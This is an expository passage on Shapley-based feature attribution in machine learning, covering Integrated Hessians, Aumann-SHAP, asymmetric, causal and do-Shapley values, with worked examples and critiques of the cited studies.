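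The main advantage of Integrated Hessians is speed with many features. For 1,000 samples with 500 features each, Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough sampling of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours. They also built regression tasks from 20 known pairwise interactions among 10 features, and measured how fast a network's error rose as they removed the interactions each method ranked highest. Integrated Hessians did best, except possibly against the sampled Shapley interaction index, where the paper's text and a figure caption disagree. The tasks included only pairwise interactions, so they did not test how the method distributes larger ones.

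A further application used a network trained on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. The method found a strong negative interaction between Venetoclax and Artemisinin, which external data confirmed.

### Aumann-SHAP

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, apply the path idea to each pure interaction separately. They explain the change between an input and a counterfactual, such as a rejected loan applicant and an altered version whom the model would accept. The method has three steps:

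1. Compute the Möbius coefficient of each set of changed features.
2. Divide each feature's move into m small steps and treat every step as a player. The worth of a group of steps is the size of the pure interaction at the point they reach.
3. Compute the Shapley value of every step and add up the steps that belong to each feature.

With m = 1 this is the ordinary equal split. For x1·x2², moving from (0,0) to (1,1) in two steps per feature gives shares of 5/12 and 7/12, and the shares approach 1/3 and 2/3 as the grid gets finer. Belahcen and Mussard prove that for smooth models the shares converge to Integrated Gradients applied to the pure interaction. Since Integrated Gradients is linear, a feature's total across all sets converges to its ordinary Integrated Gradients score. The method breaks that score down by interaction and has a version that works for tree-based models, which have no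 useful gradients.

Belahcen and Mussard call 1/3 and 2/3 the ground truth and the equal split biased, but those figures are correct only if one already accepts the straight path as the standard. The same doubt applies to their medical example, a tree-based model of heart disease. In a three-way interaction of 0.0103, the equal split gives cholesterol +0.0034 and Aumann-SHAP gives it −0.0044. They describe the positive sign as an error that could misdirect treatment. However, both numbers are cholesterol's share of one small term in the model's output, not its total contribution or its effect on a patient.

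On German credit data, Aumann-SHAP ranked the features differently from the equal split in 17 of 138 cases. In a test on one pair of handwritten digits, Belahcen and Mussard copied pixels from a 7 into a 1, starting with the highest-scoring. The classifier's probability for 7 reached 0.5 after four pixels under Aumann-SHAP and five under the equal split, and it reached 0.9 after six under both. The computation for a set of k features grows as k·(m + 1)^k, which they consider manageable up to about six features. For larger sets, they drop small interactions or sample.

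## Asymmetric Shapley values

For the moving company's applicant who is male and lifts well, conditional averaging gives each feature a Shapley value of 0.05, because either fact alone reveals the model's output and symmetry then requires equal credit. But sex affects how much people can lift, not the reverse. Frye, Rowat and Feige argue in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that an explanation should be able to reflect this. They drop symmetry, keep the other three axioms and let the user decide which features come first. If sex comes first, it gets 0.10 and lifting gets 0.

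### Why equal credit can mislead

Frye and colleagues examine what symmetry requires under conditional averaging. Two features add the same amount to every subset when, whatever else we know, learning one gives the same expected output as learning the other. This can happen because the output is unrelated to both, in which case the null player axiom already gives them zero. More often, each feature determines the other, as with age and year of birth. The Shapley value then splits the credit equally between them, regardless of which one is the cause. A user who knows the cause might prefer to give it all the credit, which would also shorten the explanation by removing features that only repeat information.

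The argument assumes conditional averaging. Under marginal averaging, the order doesn't matter, because being male gets 0.10 either way. Frye and colleagues use conditional averaging throughout because they think a method must get the correlations right before it can account for causes.

### Weights on orderings

Asymmetric Shapley values replace the Shapley value's equal weights on the orderings with any weights w(π) that are non-negative and sum to 1:

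φ_w(i) = Σ over orderings π of w(π) · [ v(i and the features before it) − v(the features before it) ].

Game theorists know these averages as random-order values, which Weber (1988) defined in *Probabilistic values for games*.

In the three-way model F with c = 6, suppose all the weight is on the single order 1, 2, 3. The output goes from 0 to 1, then to 2, then to 9, so the credits are 1, 1 and 7. The total is still 9, but the last feature receives the whole three-way term. With other weights, each feature gets 1 plus 6 times the probability that it comes last, so its credit can be anything from 1 to 7. The general formula in Möbius coefficients is

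φ_w(i) = Σ over T containing i of a(T) · P(i comes last among the members of T).

The Shapley value is the case in which that probability is always 1/|T|.

Most weightings have nothing to do with causes. Frye and colleagues propose two that do:

- **Distal**: give equal weight to every ordering in which each known cause comes before its effects, and zero to the rest.
- **Proximate**: do the same with every effect before its known causes.

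Under the distal choice, a cause gets credit for everything it reveals about the output before its effects are known, and each effect gets credit only for what it adds afterwards. The user does not need a complete causal graph. For example, a user who knows only that age comes before education can require that and leave the rest of the ordering unconstrained. If the user has no causal knowledge, all orderings get equal weight and the result is the Shapley value, while a complete causal chain leaves only one ordering.

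*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (Van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a linear example in which a gene G affects a disease state D. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and D equals γ·G plus noise. The model's output is β1·G + β2·D.

| Rule | Credit of the gene | Credit of the disease state |
|---|---|---|
| Distal ordering | β1·G + β2·γ·G | β2·(D − γ·G) |
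| Shapley, conditional | β1·G + (γ/2)·(β2·G − β1·D) | β2·D + (γ/2)·(β1·D − β2·G) |
| Shapley, marginal | β1·G | β2·D |

The gene's distal credit is its direct effect plus its effect through the disease state, which statisticians call the total effect. If β1 is zero, the model does not use the gene, yet the gene still gets β2·γ·G, twice the amount that Rozenfeld objected to in conditional Shapley values. But a doctor who wants to know why this patient has a high predicted risk may find the larger number reasonable, because the gene did contribute to the disease state.

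Van de Wiel and colleagues' claim that the ordering makes no difference under marginal averaging holds for a linear model but not for F, whose credits change from 3, 3, 3 to 1, 1, 7 even though its features are uncorrelated. An ordering therefore determines which features get credit for interactions as well as for correlated information. The causal argument against symmetry supports using it only for correlated information.

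### What the other axioms still determine

Frye and colleagues state that their values "uniquely satisfy" efficiency, linearity and null player, and cite Weber and Monderer and Samet (2002), in *Variations on the shapley value*. This claims slightly too much. According to Khmelnitskaya (1999), in *Marginalist and efficient values for TU games*, Weber did not simply delete symmetry but put another axiom in its place:

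- **Positivity**: if adding a feature never lowers v, no feature gets a negative attribution.

(Weber called it monotonicity, a name other authors use for a slightly different condition.) *How to share when context matters* makes the same distinction. Its axioms for what it calls quasi-values are efficiency, null player and additivity (a weaker form of linearity), and it adds positivity for random-order values. The slip may be due to varying usage, since *Value theory without symmetry* equates quasi-values with random-order values.

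Without the extra axiom, a rule can give a negative attribution to a feature that never lowers the value. One such rule for three features divides the Möbius coefficients as follows. Each feature keeps its own coefficient. The coefficient of {1,2} goes to feature 2, that of {1,3} goes to feature 3, and features 2 and 3 split that of {2,3}. Feature 1 gets all of the triple's coefficient. This rule satisfies efficiency, linearity and null player. Now let v be 1 when feature 1 is present with at least one other feature, and 0 otherwise. Both pairs containing feature 1 have coefficient 1 and the triple has −1, so features 1, 2 and 3 get −1, 1 and 1. Feature 1 gets a negative attribution even though v is always 0 without it and adding it never lowers v. No probability distribution over orderings can produce this rule, because feature 1 would always have to come last of the three without ever coming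 after feature 2.

Without positivity, the three axioms also allow averages in which some orderings have negative weights, as long as the weights sum to 1. For three or more features, a theorem of Khmelnitskaya's implies that every method satisfying the axioms is an average over orderings with weights that sum to 1. The lack of positivity makes no practical difference to users, because Frye and colleagues define the weights as probabilities.

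Even with positivity, these axioms don't pick out a single rule as Shapley's do, which is the larger loss. They allow a family of rules with a weight for every ordering of the features, and five features already have 120 orderings. An ordering that follows the causes, one that reverses them and an alphabetical one all satisfy the axioms equally well. A particular set of credits is therefore justified only by the user's reason for choosing the weights.

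Weighted Shapley values are a smaller family from game theory with one weight per feature, which Dehez (2015) reviews in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*. The members of a set divide its Möbius coefficient in proportion to their weights. With weights 1, 2 and 3, the three-way term of 6 in F splits into 1, 2 and 3, and the credits are 2, 3 and 4. A strict order in which causes come first is a limiting case, where the causes' weights become negligible relative to those of their effects. The weights don't simply measure importance, because a larger weight can lower a player's payoff when joint effects are negative, which Dehez credits Guillermo Owen with noticing in 1968. If the three-way term c is −3, the same weights give credits of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, so the feature with the largest weight gets the lowest credit.

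### Income, admissions and seizures

Frye and colleagues tested their method on whole datasets. They explained the probability that the model gave to the correct class for each data point, then averaged each feature's credits. These averages sum to the accuracy that the features add, where accuracy is how often a class drawn at random from the model's probabilities would be correct.

The first dataset was a US census sample, on which they trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, which included education, marital status and occupation, and left the order within each group free. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value under conditional averaging but the largest asymmetric value, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. That is a lot for one feature, because the model's 85% accuracy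 was 9 points above the 76% it would have reached by always guessing the more common class.

Their explanation is that sex predicts marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the model relies on. The ordering gives sex the credit for all of that shared information. This is reasonable because sex comes before those features in life, but the credit still measures prediction. It would be just as large if sex and marital status were correlated only because men and women entered the sample in different ways.

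The second test used artificial data on college admissions, for which Frye and colleagues knew the right answer. Applicants had a gender, a test score and a choice of two departments. Four fifths of the women chose the more competitive department, but only one fifth of the men did. In the fair version, admission depended only on score and department, and the college admitted 62% of men and 38% of women. In the unfair version, admission also depended on a referral that the data did not record, which two thirds of the men and one third of the women had. The college then admitted 64% of men and 36% of women, so the rates alone hardly distinguish the two versions.

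Frye and colleagues looked for what the fairness literature calls unresolved discrimination, in this case any influence of gender on admission that does not pass through choices the user considers legitimate, called resolving variables. They used a variant of the proximate ordering that places department, a resolving variable, before gender. Gender then gets credit only for what it adds once the department is known. This credit was practically zero for the network trained on fair data and clearly above zero for the one trained on unfair data. Ordinary Shapley values are generally non-zero in both cases.

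This works as a demonstration, but the test was easy. In the fair data, gender adds no information once the score and department are known, so a well-trained network should ignore it, and marginal averaging would also give it about zero. The ordering would matter more if the network relied on a proxy for gender, such as a hobby. Marginal averaging would credit only the hobby, whereas the asymmetric value could attribute some of the effect to gender. The result also depends on which variables are chosen as resolving. If the college had steered women towards the competitive department, the model would still count as fair under the same calculation.

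The third dataset consisted of brain recordings, each one second long and divided into 178 time steps. A recurrent network, which reads a series step by step, classified each recording as showing a seizure or not, with 98.3% accuracy. Frye and colleagues computed asymmetric Shapley values using the chronological order of the steps. These values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while the ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of 10 over the whole second.

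The result shows that about a seventh of a second is nearly enough to recognise a seizure. It does not show that the first 25 steps are special, because each recording is an arbitrary snapshot and a reversed ordering would presumably concentrate the credit at the other end. Some of the difference between the two methods may also come from the averaging and not from the ordering, because the Shapley values used marginal averaging and the asymmetric values used conditional averaging.

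Frye and colleagues then checked the credits against retrained models. With a fixed order, the credits of the first t steps sum to the accuracy that the model gains from those steps alone. They trained separate networks on the first t steps, five times for each t, and the networks' accuracies closely followed the running total of the credits. A user could therefore estimate, without training new models, how much accuracy would be lost by dropping some features. This use doesn't depend on the ordering, though, because the sum of the first t credits is v of those t steps minus v(∅), which anyone who can compute v can calculate directly.

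### An order with no causal effect behind it

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) raises the main objection, using a model that computes the XOR of two binary features: its output is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the features are independent and each is 1 half the time. The average output is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 when we learn either feature alone. If the output is 1, whichever feature we learn second therefore gets the remaining 1/2. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/4.

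Now suppose someone adds a causal arrow of strength zero from the first feature to the second. The data and the model stay the same, but the distal ordering now puts the first feature first, so the credits change from 1/4 and 1/4 to 0 and 1/2.

The jump is just as large when the causal link is real but weak. Heskes and colleagues let the two features agree with probability (1 + ε)/2, where ε is the strength of the link, and explained an input where both are 0. Conditional Shapley values give each feature −(1 − ε)/4. The distal ordering gives 0 to the first feature and −(1 − ε)/2 to the second. As ε shrinks to zero, the asymmetric values approach 0 and −1/2, whereas each feature gets −1/4 when the causal graph has no arrow between them. Simulations with trained networks, 100 for each strength, showed the same jump.

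The interaction causes this, and F behaves in the same way. For an additive model with independent features, every ordering gives the same credits and a useless arrow changes nothing. The objection is therefore most serious for models with strong interactions, where the choice of ordering determines how to divide credit for a joint effect, even though causal knowledge doesn't justify that division. For example, education shouldn't get all the credit for its joint effect with age on the output just because age comes first.

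Frye and colleagues anticipated a version of this worry. They say users should include only causal relations that a domain expert has verified, because wrong ones would cancel the method's benefits, and they regard this requirement as a tradeoff for flexibility, not a flaw. Their reply covers the case of zero strength, since an expert would reject an arrow with no effect, but not the case of a weak but genuine link, where the credits still change abruptly even though the order is correct.

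One could soften the jump within the same family by putting probability p on the causal order and 1 − p on its reverse. The XOR credits are then (1 − p)/2 and p/2, which move smoothly from equal shares at p = 1/2 to 0 and 1/2 at p = 1. But the axioms don't determine how p should depend on causal strength, so someone would have to choose that relationship.

Heskes and colleagues also object that an ordering cannot express every causal situation. Their example is a model that predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea and does not use obesity. Obesity and apnoea might each make the other worse, or a genetic predisposition might cause both. In the second case, changing obesity would leave apnoea and the prediction unchanged. Neither condition precedes the other in either case, so both orders get equal weight, and conditional averaging gives obesity the same credit in both cases. Causal Shapley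 values distinguish the cases by changing the value function. Heskes and colleagues prove that when there are no hidden common causes, the distal ordering with conditional averaging gives the same credits as that value function under the same ordering.

They think asymmetric values may be preferable where causes follow a clear order in time, since some psychological theories hold that people mainly blame or credit the root cause of a chain of events. They still argue for keeping symmetry, because they say it makes the result much less sensitive to mistakes in the causal model.

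### Computing the values

Using fewer orderings reduces the computation for some causal graphs. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) starts with the naive Bayes structure, in which one root feature influences all the others and these are independent once the root is known. Earlier work had shown that computing exact conditional Shapley values for this structure is #P-hard even when the model depends on a single feature, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm for it.

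Asymmetric values avoid the difficulty if the network also serves as the causal graph. The root must come first, so its credit is v(root) − v(∅), which requires only two averages of the model. Every other feature is added after the root is known, when the remaining features are independent, so their credits are ordinary Shapley values for independent data. Companeetz and colleagues prove that asymmetric values are tractable under naive Bayes for exactly those kinds of model, including decision trees, whose Shapley values are tractable when features are independent.

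For other graphs, the orderings that put the same set of features ahead of a given one can be grouped, as in the usual Shapley formula, so a program needs to evaluate each set only once. In a causal graph shaped like a tree, a feature's ancestors always come before it and its descendants after it, so only features on unrelated branches can come either before or after. Companeetz and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the possible sets and counts the orderings for each. Its output depends only on the graph, so a user can reuse it when the model changes.

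Using distinct sets instead of orderings can greatly reduce the computation. A version of Child, a standard test network, has 7.41 × 10¹¹ permitted orderings but only about 2,000 distinct sets per feature on average, and the algorithm found them all in less than a second. The number of sets depends more on the number of branches than on the depth of the tree, although Companeetz and colleagues say that it is small when the tree is shallow. A single chain has one set per feature however long it is, but a two-level tree whose root has 20 direct effects has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 sets for each effect, because any combination of the other 19 may come before it.

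When there are too many sets, one can sample orderings. The sampler builds each ordering from the front. At each step it picks a feature whose causes are all in place already, with probability proportional to the number of complete orderings that could follow. Counting these orderings is intractable for general graphs but feasible for graphs that have no loops even when one ignores the direction of the arrows. Companeetz and colleagues removed some arrows from Child to give it this property. With 1,000 sampled orderings, which took about a second to draw, the average relative error was around 8%, and the largest relative errors occurred where the true value was tiny.

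These figures leave out the computation needed to evaluate v. In the experiments, the models were decision trees and the data followed a known network, so exact conditional averages took little computation. For a neural network and real data, those averages have to be estimated, and a clever treatment of the orderings doesn't help with that.

### Gene activity and tumour stage

Van de Wiel and colleagues apply the method to a common puzzle in medicine, where adding thousands of gene measurements to a model that already includes a few clinical variables barely improves its predictions. In their data on 845 patients with colorectal cancer, a random forest predicted relapse with a C-index of 0.754 with the genes and 0.731 without them. The C-index is the share of comparable pairs of patients for whom the model correctly predicts who relapses first, so random guessing would give 0.5.

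They argue that this small drop of 0.023 understates the importance of the genes, because tumour stage carries much of the same information and makes up for their absence. Genetic changes are often close to the root cause of a cancer, so some of the effect of stage may be an effect of the genes. They therefore required the genetic features to come before tumour stage in the ordering and left age, gender and tumour site unconstrained. The credits below divide the amount by which the C-index exceeds 0.5 for the 169 patients in the test set.

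| Feature | Shapley | Genes before stage |
|---|---|---|
| Genes | 0.130 | 0.173 |
| Tumour stage | 0.091 | 0.062 |
| Age | 0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gender | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Tumour site | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Two other kinds of model showed the same shift from stage to genes.

To keep the number of subsets small, Van de Wiel and colleagues treat the activity levels of the 500 most variable genes as one feature and two summaries of the gene data as separate features. They also replace the sum over orderings with a sum over subsets. The weight of a subset S for feature h is the number of permitted orderings of S, times the number of permitted orderings of the features after h, divided by the number of permitted orderings of all the features. For example, if the features are genes, stage and age, and genes must come before stage, three orderings are permitted. Only genes come before stage in one of them,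 and both genes and age do in the other two, so the weights for stage are 1/3 and 2/3. Because the weights differ between features, KernelSHAP's single regression no longer works, so Van de Wiel and colleagues sample subsets for larger problems.

To average over missing genes, they first reduced the 500 activity levels to 10 summary numbers, which captured about half of the variation. They drew those numbers at random given the known features, then inserted the full gene profile of the real patient whose numbers matched best. This keeps the inputs realistic, but the credits depend on how well 10 numbers capture the link between genes and stage. Using 20 numbers instead did not change the overall results.

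The genes thus have three scores, 0.023, 0.130 and 0.173. Which one is useful depends on the decision, although the paper's title calls the asymmetric value an "honest" measure. For a hospital that already records tumour stage and is deciding whether to pay for a gene test, the useful score is 0.023, because that is roughly what the test would add. The 0.173 is closer to what a biologist wants to know, if the assumed order is right. The order is less certain for gene activity than for inherited mutations, because gene activity in a tumour can also change as the disease advances.

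The rise from 0.130 to 0.173 is not evidence for the order either, because it results from assuming that order. Van de Wiel and colleagues warn against interpreting the credits causally without further assumptions. They considered causal Shapley values, which aim to measure the effect of an intervention, but these require knowing whether the genes and a variable such as age are correlated because they influence each other or because something else affects both. They say this information is often missing in clinical data, and that both may contribute to the correlation.

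## Causal Shapley values

Asymmetric Shapley values incorporate causal knowledge by restricting the order in which features arrive. Heskes and colleagues keep all the orderings but change the game. In their causal Shapley values, v(S) is the model's expected output when the features in S are set to their values by intervention rather than merely observed. The attributions are the ordinary Shapley values of this game, so efficiency, linearity, symmetry and null player hold.

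### Observing and intervening

Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to distinguish setting a variable to a value from learning that it has that value. The operator requires a causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and random noise. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the causal graph. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x, and the variables downstream of X respond to the change. This removes the arrows into X, so the value of X no longer gives any information about its causes.

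In the moving company's data, everyone who lifts well is a man, so the probability that an applicant is male is 1 given that the applicant lifts well. But training an applicant to lift well would not change the applicant's sex, so the probability given do(lifts well) is still 0.9.

The causal value function is

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ].

For the model that recommends every man, v is 0.9 with nothing set, 1 with sex set, 0.9 with lifting set and 1 with both set. Being male therefore gets a credit of 0.10 and lifting gets 0. Asymmetric Shapley values give the same credits when sex comes first, but causal Shapley values also satisfy symmetry.

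### Direct and indirect effects

Adding feature i to S can change the expected output in two ways. The model may use the value x_i, and setting i may also change other features that the model uses. Heskes and colleagues separate the two with an intermediate quantity,

m = E[ f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(X_S = x_S) ],

which gives the model the value x_i but leaves the remaining features distributed as if nobody had touched i. Then

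- the **direct effect** is m − v(S), and
- the **indirect effect** is v(S ∪ {i}) − m.

The marginal contribution of feature i is the sum of a direct and an indirect effect, and averaging each effect over the orderings splits φ(i) into a direct and an indirect part. Under marginal averaging, the indirect part is always zero because setting one feature never changes the others.

### Four causal structures

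Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a linear model that ignores its first feature, f = β·x2. Both features have mean 0, and the expected value of X2 given x1 is α·x1. Four causal structures can produce the same data:

- **Chain**: X1 causes X2, as season affects temperature.
- **Fork**: X2 causes X1. (X2 also feeds the output, hence the name.)
- **Confounder**: a hidden third variable causes both.
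- **Cycle**: each feature influences the other.

Only three patterns of credit occur. The last column uses α = 0.5, β = 2, x1 = 4 and x2 = 3, so the output is 6.

| Pattern | Credit of X1 | Credit of X2 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct only | 0 | βx2 | 0 and 6 |
| Even split | ½αβx1 | βx2 − ½αβx1 | 2 and 4 |
| Root cause | αβx1 | βx2 − αβx1 | 4 and 2 |

In the chain, setting X1 to 4 raises the expected value of X2 to 2 and the expected output to 4. Setting X2 makes the output 6, whether or not X1 is also set. X1 therefore adds 4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its causal Shapley value is 2. In the fork and the confounder, setting X1 does not affect X2, so X1 adds 0 in both orders. In the cycle, setting X1 affects X2, and the credits are the same as in the chain.

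Bucur (2025), in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, lists the pattern for each method:

| Method | Chain | Fork | Confounder | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | direct only | direct only | direct only | direct only |
| Conditional | even split | even split | even split | even split |
| Asymmetric conditional | root cause | direct only | even split | even split |
| Causal | even split | direct only | direct only | even split |
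| Asymmetric causal | root cause | direct only | direct only | even split |

Marginal and conditional Shapley values cannot distinguish the causal structures because they depend only on the model and the data. Asymmetric conditional values cannot distinguish a confounder from a cycle, such as the one between obesity and sleep apnoea, but both causal versions can.

The causal game also changes the credits when the model uses both features. In the earlier example of a gene G that affects a disease state D, conditional averaging gave the gene β1·G + (γ/2)·(β2·G − β1·D). The causal version gives it β1·G + (γ/2)·β2·G. The missing term was credit that the disease state received for being correlated with the gene, and the causal game removes it because the disease state does not influence the gene.

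### Credit for a feature the model ignores

In the chain, X1 gets a credit of 2 even though the model's formula does not contain it. The null player axiom still holds because setting X1 changes v, but many users expect the axiom to guarantee that a feature the model ignores gets zero.

Suppose the moving company switches to a model that ignores sex and recommends everyone who lifts well. Half the applicants lift well, but five ninths of the men do. If sex affects lifting and nothing else affects both, being male gets a causal Shapley value of 0.03 and lifting gets 0.47. The 0.03 would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses sex as an input, but it is informative for someone who wants to know whether the model favours men.

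A feature that the model uses can also have a causal Shapley value of zero. If the model in the chain is changed to f = −0.5·x1 + 2·x2, the first feature has a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of +2, which sum to zero.

Reporting the two effects separately solves much of this problem. A feature that the model ignores always has a direct effect of zero, because inserting its value into the model changes nothing. The direct effect can differ from the marginal Shapley value. In the chain with f = 2·x2, all of the second feature's credit is direct, but that credit is 4 under the causal game and 6 under marginal averaging.

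Causal Shapley values can also produce unrealistic inputs. Rozenfeld objected that marginal averaging creates licensed drivers under 16. With causal Shapley values, setting age to 12 removes the licence, but setting the licence does not change age, so the inputs still include licensed children.

### Intervening on the inputs instead

Before causal Shapley values appeared, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, had used the do-operator to defend marginal averaging. They distinguish a real feature, such as a person's actual income, from the input, which is the number that someone passes to the program. Normally the two are equal, but an intervention on the input breaks the link. Typing a different income into the program changes neither the person's income nor any other number that the program receives. The other inputs therefore keep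 their usual joint distribution, and

E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ],

which is marginal averaging. (This is why some papers call marginal averaging "interventional".) The argument holds whatever the causal relations between the real features, since the only causal fact it requires is that the inputs determine the output.

In the theory behind SHAP, Lundberg and Lee defined v by conditional averaging and used marginal averaging as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averaging is the correct quantity, and that researchers who tried to bring SHAP closer to conditional averaging were making it worse. They show that conditional averaging can credit a feature the model ignores, as in the moving company example.

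Janzing and colleagues also answer the complaint that marginal averaging can give features unequal attributions even when the model uses them in the same way. Let f = x1 + x2, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If the first is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in 50%, their attributions at the input (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.5. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable because the second value is further from its average and so contributes more to the difference from the average output. The same argument applies to the moving company's model that recommends only men who lift well, where being male got 0.05 and lifting got 0.45.

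Their experiments add little to the argument. They tested linear models on simulated data and on smartphone sensor data, and defined the correct attribution as a feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its mean. Marginal Shapley values came much closer to this standard than conditional ones. But for a linear model that standard is exactly the marginal Shapley value, so only sampling error could make the marginal estimates differ from it.

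Heskes and colleagues do not dispute the derivation, but they choose not to separate inputs from real features, because they want an explanation to include the causal relations in the world. They object that marginal values can assign zero credit to a root cause with strong indirect effects, such as a genetic marker, although people usually credit such causes. They cite norm theory, a psychological account in which people explain an event by comparing it with a more normal alternative, so 13 degrees calls for a different explanation in winter, when it is warm for the season, than in autumn, when it is cool.

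Janzing and colleagues are therefore explaining how the program's output would change if someone gave it different inputs, whereas Heskes and colleagues are explaining how facts about a person or a day led to the prediction, partly by affecting other facts. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Under marginal averaging, setting education to "degree" leaves age and seniority unchanged. In the causal game, the degree affects seniority but not age. Conditional averaging shifts both, even though getting a degree cannot change someone's age.

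For checking or debugging a program, the argument of Janzing and colleagues seems decisive, and their approach has the advantage of not needing a causal graph. But the argument does not show that the other question is a mistake. Janzing and Blöbaum themselves later co-wrote a paper on do-Shapley values, which account for features' effects on one another.

### Using partial causal knowledge

With a complete causal graph and no hidden common causes, one can compute v(S) from ordinary data. Go through the features in causal order, keep those in S fixed, and draw each of the others from its distribution given its direct causes. In symbols,

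P(X_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π over j not in S of P(X_j | parents of j),

where any parent that belongs to S takes its fixed value.

Few users have such a graph, so Heskes and colleagues use causal chain graphs, which require only an order between groups of features. Within each group, the user has to say where the correlations come from:

- If a **hidden common cause** produces them, setting one member does not affect the others. The missing members depend only on earlier groups.
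- If the members **influence one another**, setting one does affect the rest. The missing members depend on earlier groups and on the members already set.

Marginal and conditional Shapley values are the two extreme cases of causal Shapley values. Treating all features as one group with a hidden common cause gives the marginal values, and treating them as one group of mutual influence gives the conditional values. A user choosing between the two methods can ask which assumption is closer to the truth.

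Heskes and colleagues' pseudocode departs from their theorem by drawing the missing members of a group with a hidden common cause independently of one another. The missing members still share that cause, so a program should draw them jointly.

Users may not even know the order of the groups. Bucur describes a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 in the United States in which researchers considered three plausible partial graphs. Repeating the calculation for each graph at least shows which attributions depend on the assumed order.

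### Two days of bike rentals

Heskes and colleagues tried the method on daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. They trained boosted trees on seven features: the number of days since January 2011, two variables that encode the season, and temperature, perceived temperature, wind speed and humidity. In the causal order, they placed the number of days first, season second and weather last. They assumed that the two season variables share a hidden common cause and that the weather variables influence one another. To estimate the distributions, they assumed that the features were jointly Gaussian.

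Two days in 2012 show the difference between the methods. On 10 October the temperature was 13 degrees Celsius and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On 3 December it was 13.27 degrees and the model predicted 6,241. These values were low for October but high for December.

- **Marginal** Shapley values gave nearly the same explanation for both days, based almost entirely on temperature.
- **Asymmetric** Shapley values gave most of the credit to the main season variable.
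- **Causal** Shapley values divided the credit between season and temperature, and so explained the two days differently.

Heskes and colleagues consider the last explanation the most natural, but they say that user studies are still needed. The example cannot show whether they are right, because there is no correct answer to compare with. If the model mainly uses temperature, the marginal explanation describes it accurately. The causal credits also depend on a doubtful assumption about the season variables, the cosine and sine of the same date. Neither can change without the other, but the calculation sets one and draws the other from its usual distribution, so most of the resulting combinations match no date.

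### From predictions to real outcomes

The same formula can explain a real outcome instead of a model's output. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, give the example of a video streaming company that wants to know how sales calls, discounts, bug reports and other factors affect whether customers stay. Unlike a model's output, this outcome can't be computed by running a program on new inputs. Their do-Shapley values use v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ], where Y is the outcome. If Y is a model's output, this game is the same as the causal Shapley game.

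Jung and colleagues state axioms about interventions directly instead of about an abstract game:

- **Perfect assignment**: the contributions sum to the expected outcome when all features are set. (They take the average outcome to be zero.)
- **Causal irrelevance**: a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of the outcome, whatever else is set.
- **Causal symmetry**: two features get equal contributions if setting either has the same effect on the outcome, whatever else is set.
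- **Causal approximation**: the contributions of the features in S, added together, approximate E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] as well as possible under some weighted least-squares criterion.

They prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy all four axioms, and stress that the axioms do not presuppose any value function. This is true only formally, since the fourth axiom specifies the interventional expectation as the quantity to approximate. Anyone who accepts that axiom has already chosen the value function.

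Do-Shapley values require the results of interventions that nobody has carried out. An interventional quantity is identifiable if the causal graph and observational data are enough to determine it. Hidden common causes can prevent this. For example, if a hidden trait makes customers more likely both to get a discount and to stay, the data alone may not show how much the discount affected retention.

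Jung and colleagues give a sufficient condition for all the do-Shapley values to be identifiable, which a program can check quickly. Two variables are linked if a hidden common cause affects both, and the condition is that no chain of these links connects any feature to one of its own direct effects. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* gives a necessary and sufficient condition: each of the d interventions that set a single feature must be identifiable. This requires d checks instead of up to 2^d, and users can run them before training anything.

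### Estimating and computing do-Shapley values

Identifiability guarantees that a formula for v(S) exists, but each subset may need a different formula, with its own statistical models to fit. Parafita and colleagues avoid this by training a single causal model. They take the graph as given, use neural networks for the equations, and fit the model to the data. To estimate v(S), they fix the features in S and simulate the rest. The learned equations may differ from the true ones, but if v(S) is identifiable, any causal model with the right graph and data distribution gives the same value for it.

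In simulations with known true values, causal models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a purely linear model did poorly. The method still depends on the causal graph being correct. It also lacks the tolerance to some errors in the fitted models that one of Jung and colleagues' estimators has.

Parafita and colleagues also reduce the number of subsets. In a chain A → B → Y, setting A makes no difference once B is fixed, so v({A,B}) = v({B}). The Shapley values are then

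φ(A) = ½·[ v({A}) − v(∅) ] and φ(B) = v({B}) − ½·[ v({A}) + v(∅) ],

which require three evaluations instead of four. In general, one can drop a feature from S if every path from it to the outcome passes through another member of S. Parafita and colleagues reduce each subset in this way and store the result for reuse. On random graphs this made the calculation about ten times faster than evaluating every subset, and about twice as fast as storing results without the reduction. For one prediction with 100 features and 1,000 sampled orderings, the time fell only from 26 minutes to 21.

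*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* groups subsets with the same reduced form into classes and rewrites each Shapley value as a weighted sum with one term per class. Its algorithm starts from the full set and removes features one at a time, finding every class without listing all the subsets. A chain of d features has only d + 1 classes, counting the empty set, but some graphs have 2^d. On causal graphs learned from 156 real datasets, the number of classes was usually well below 2^d.

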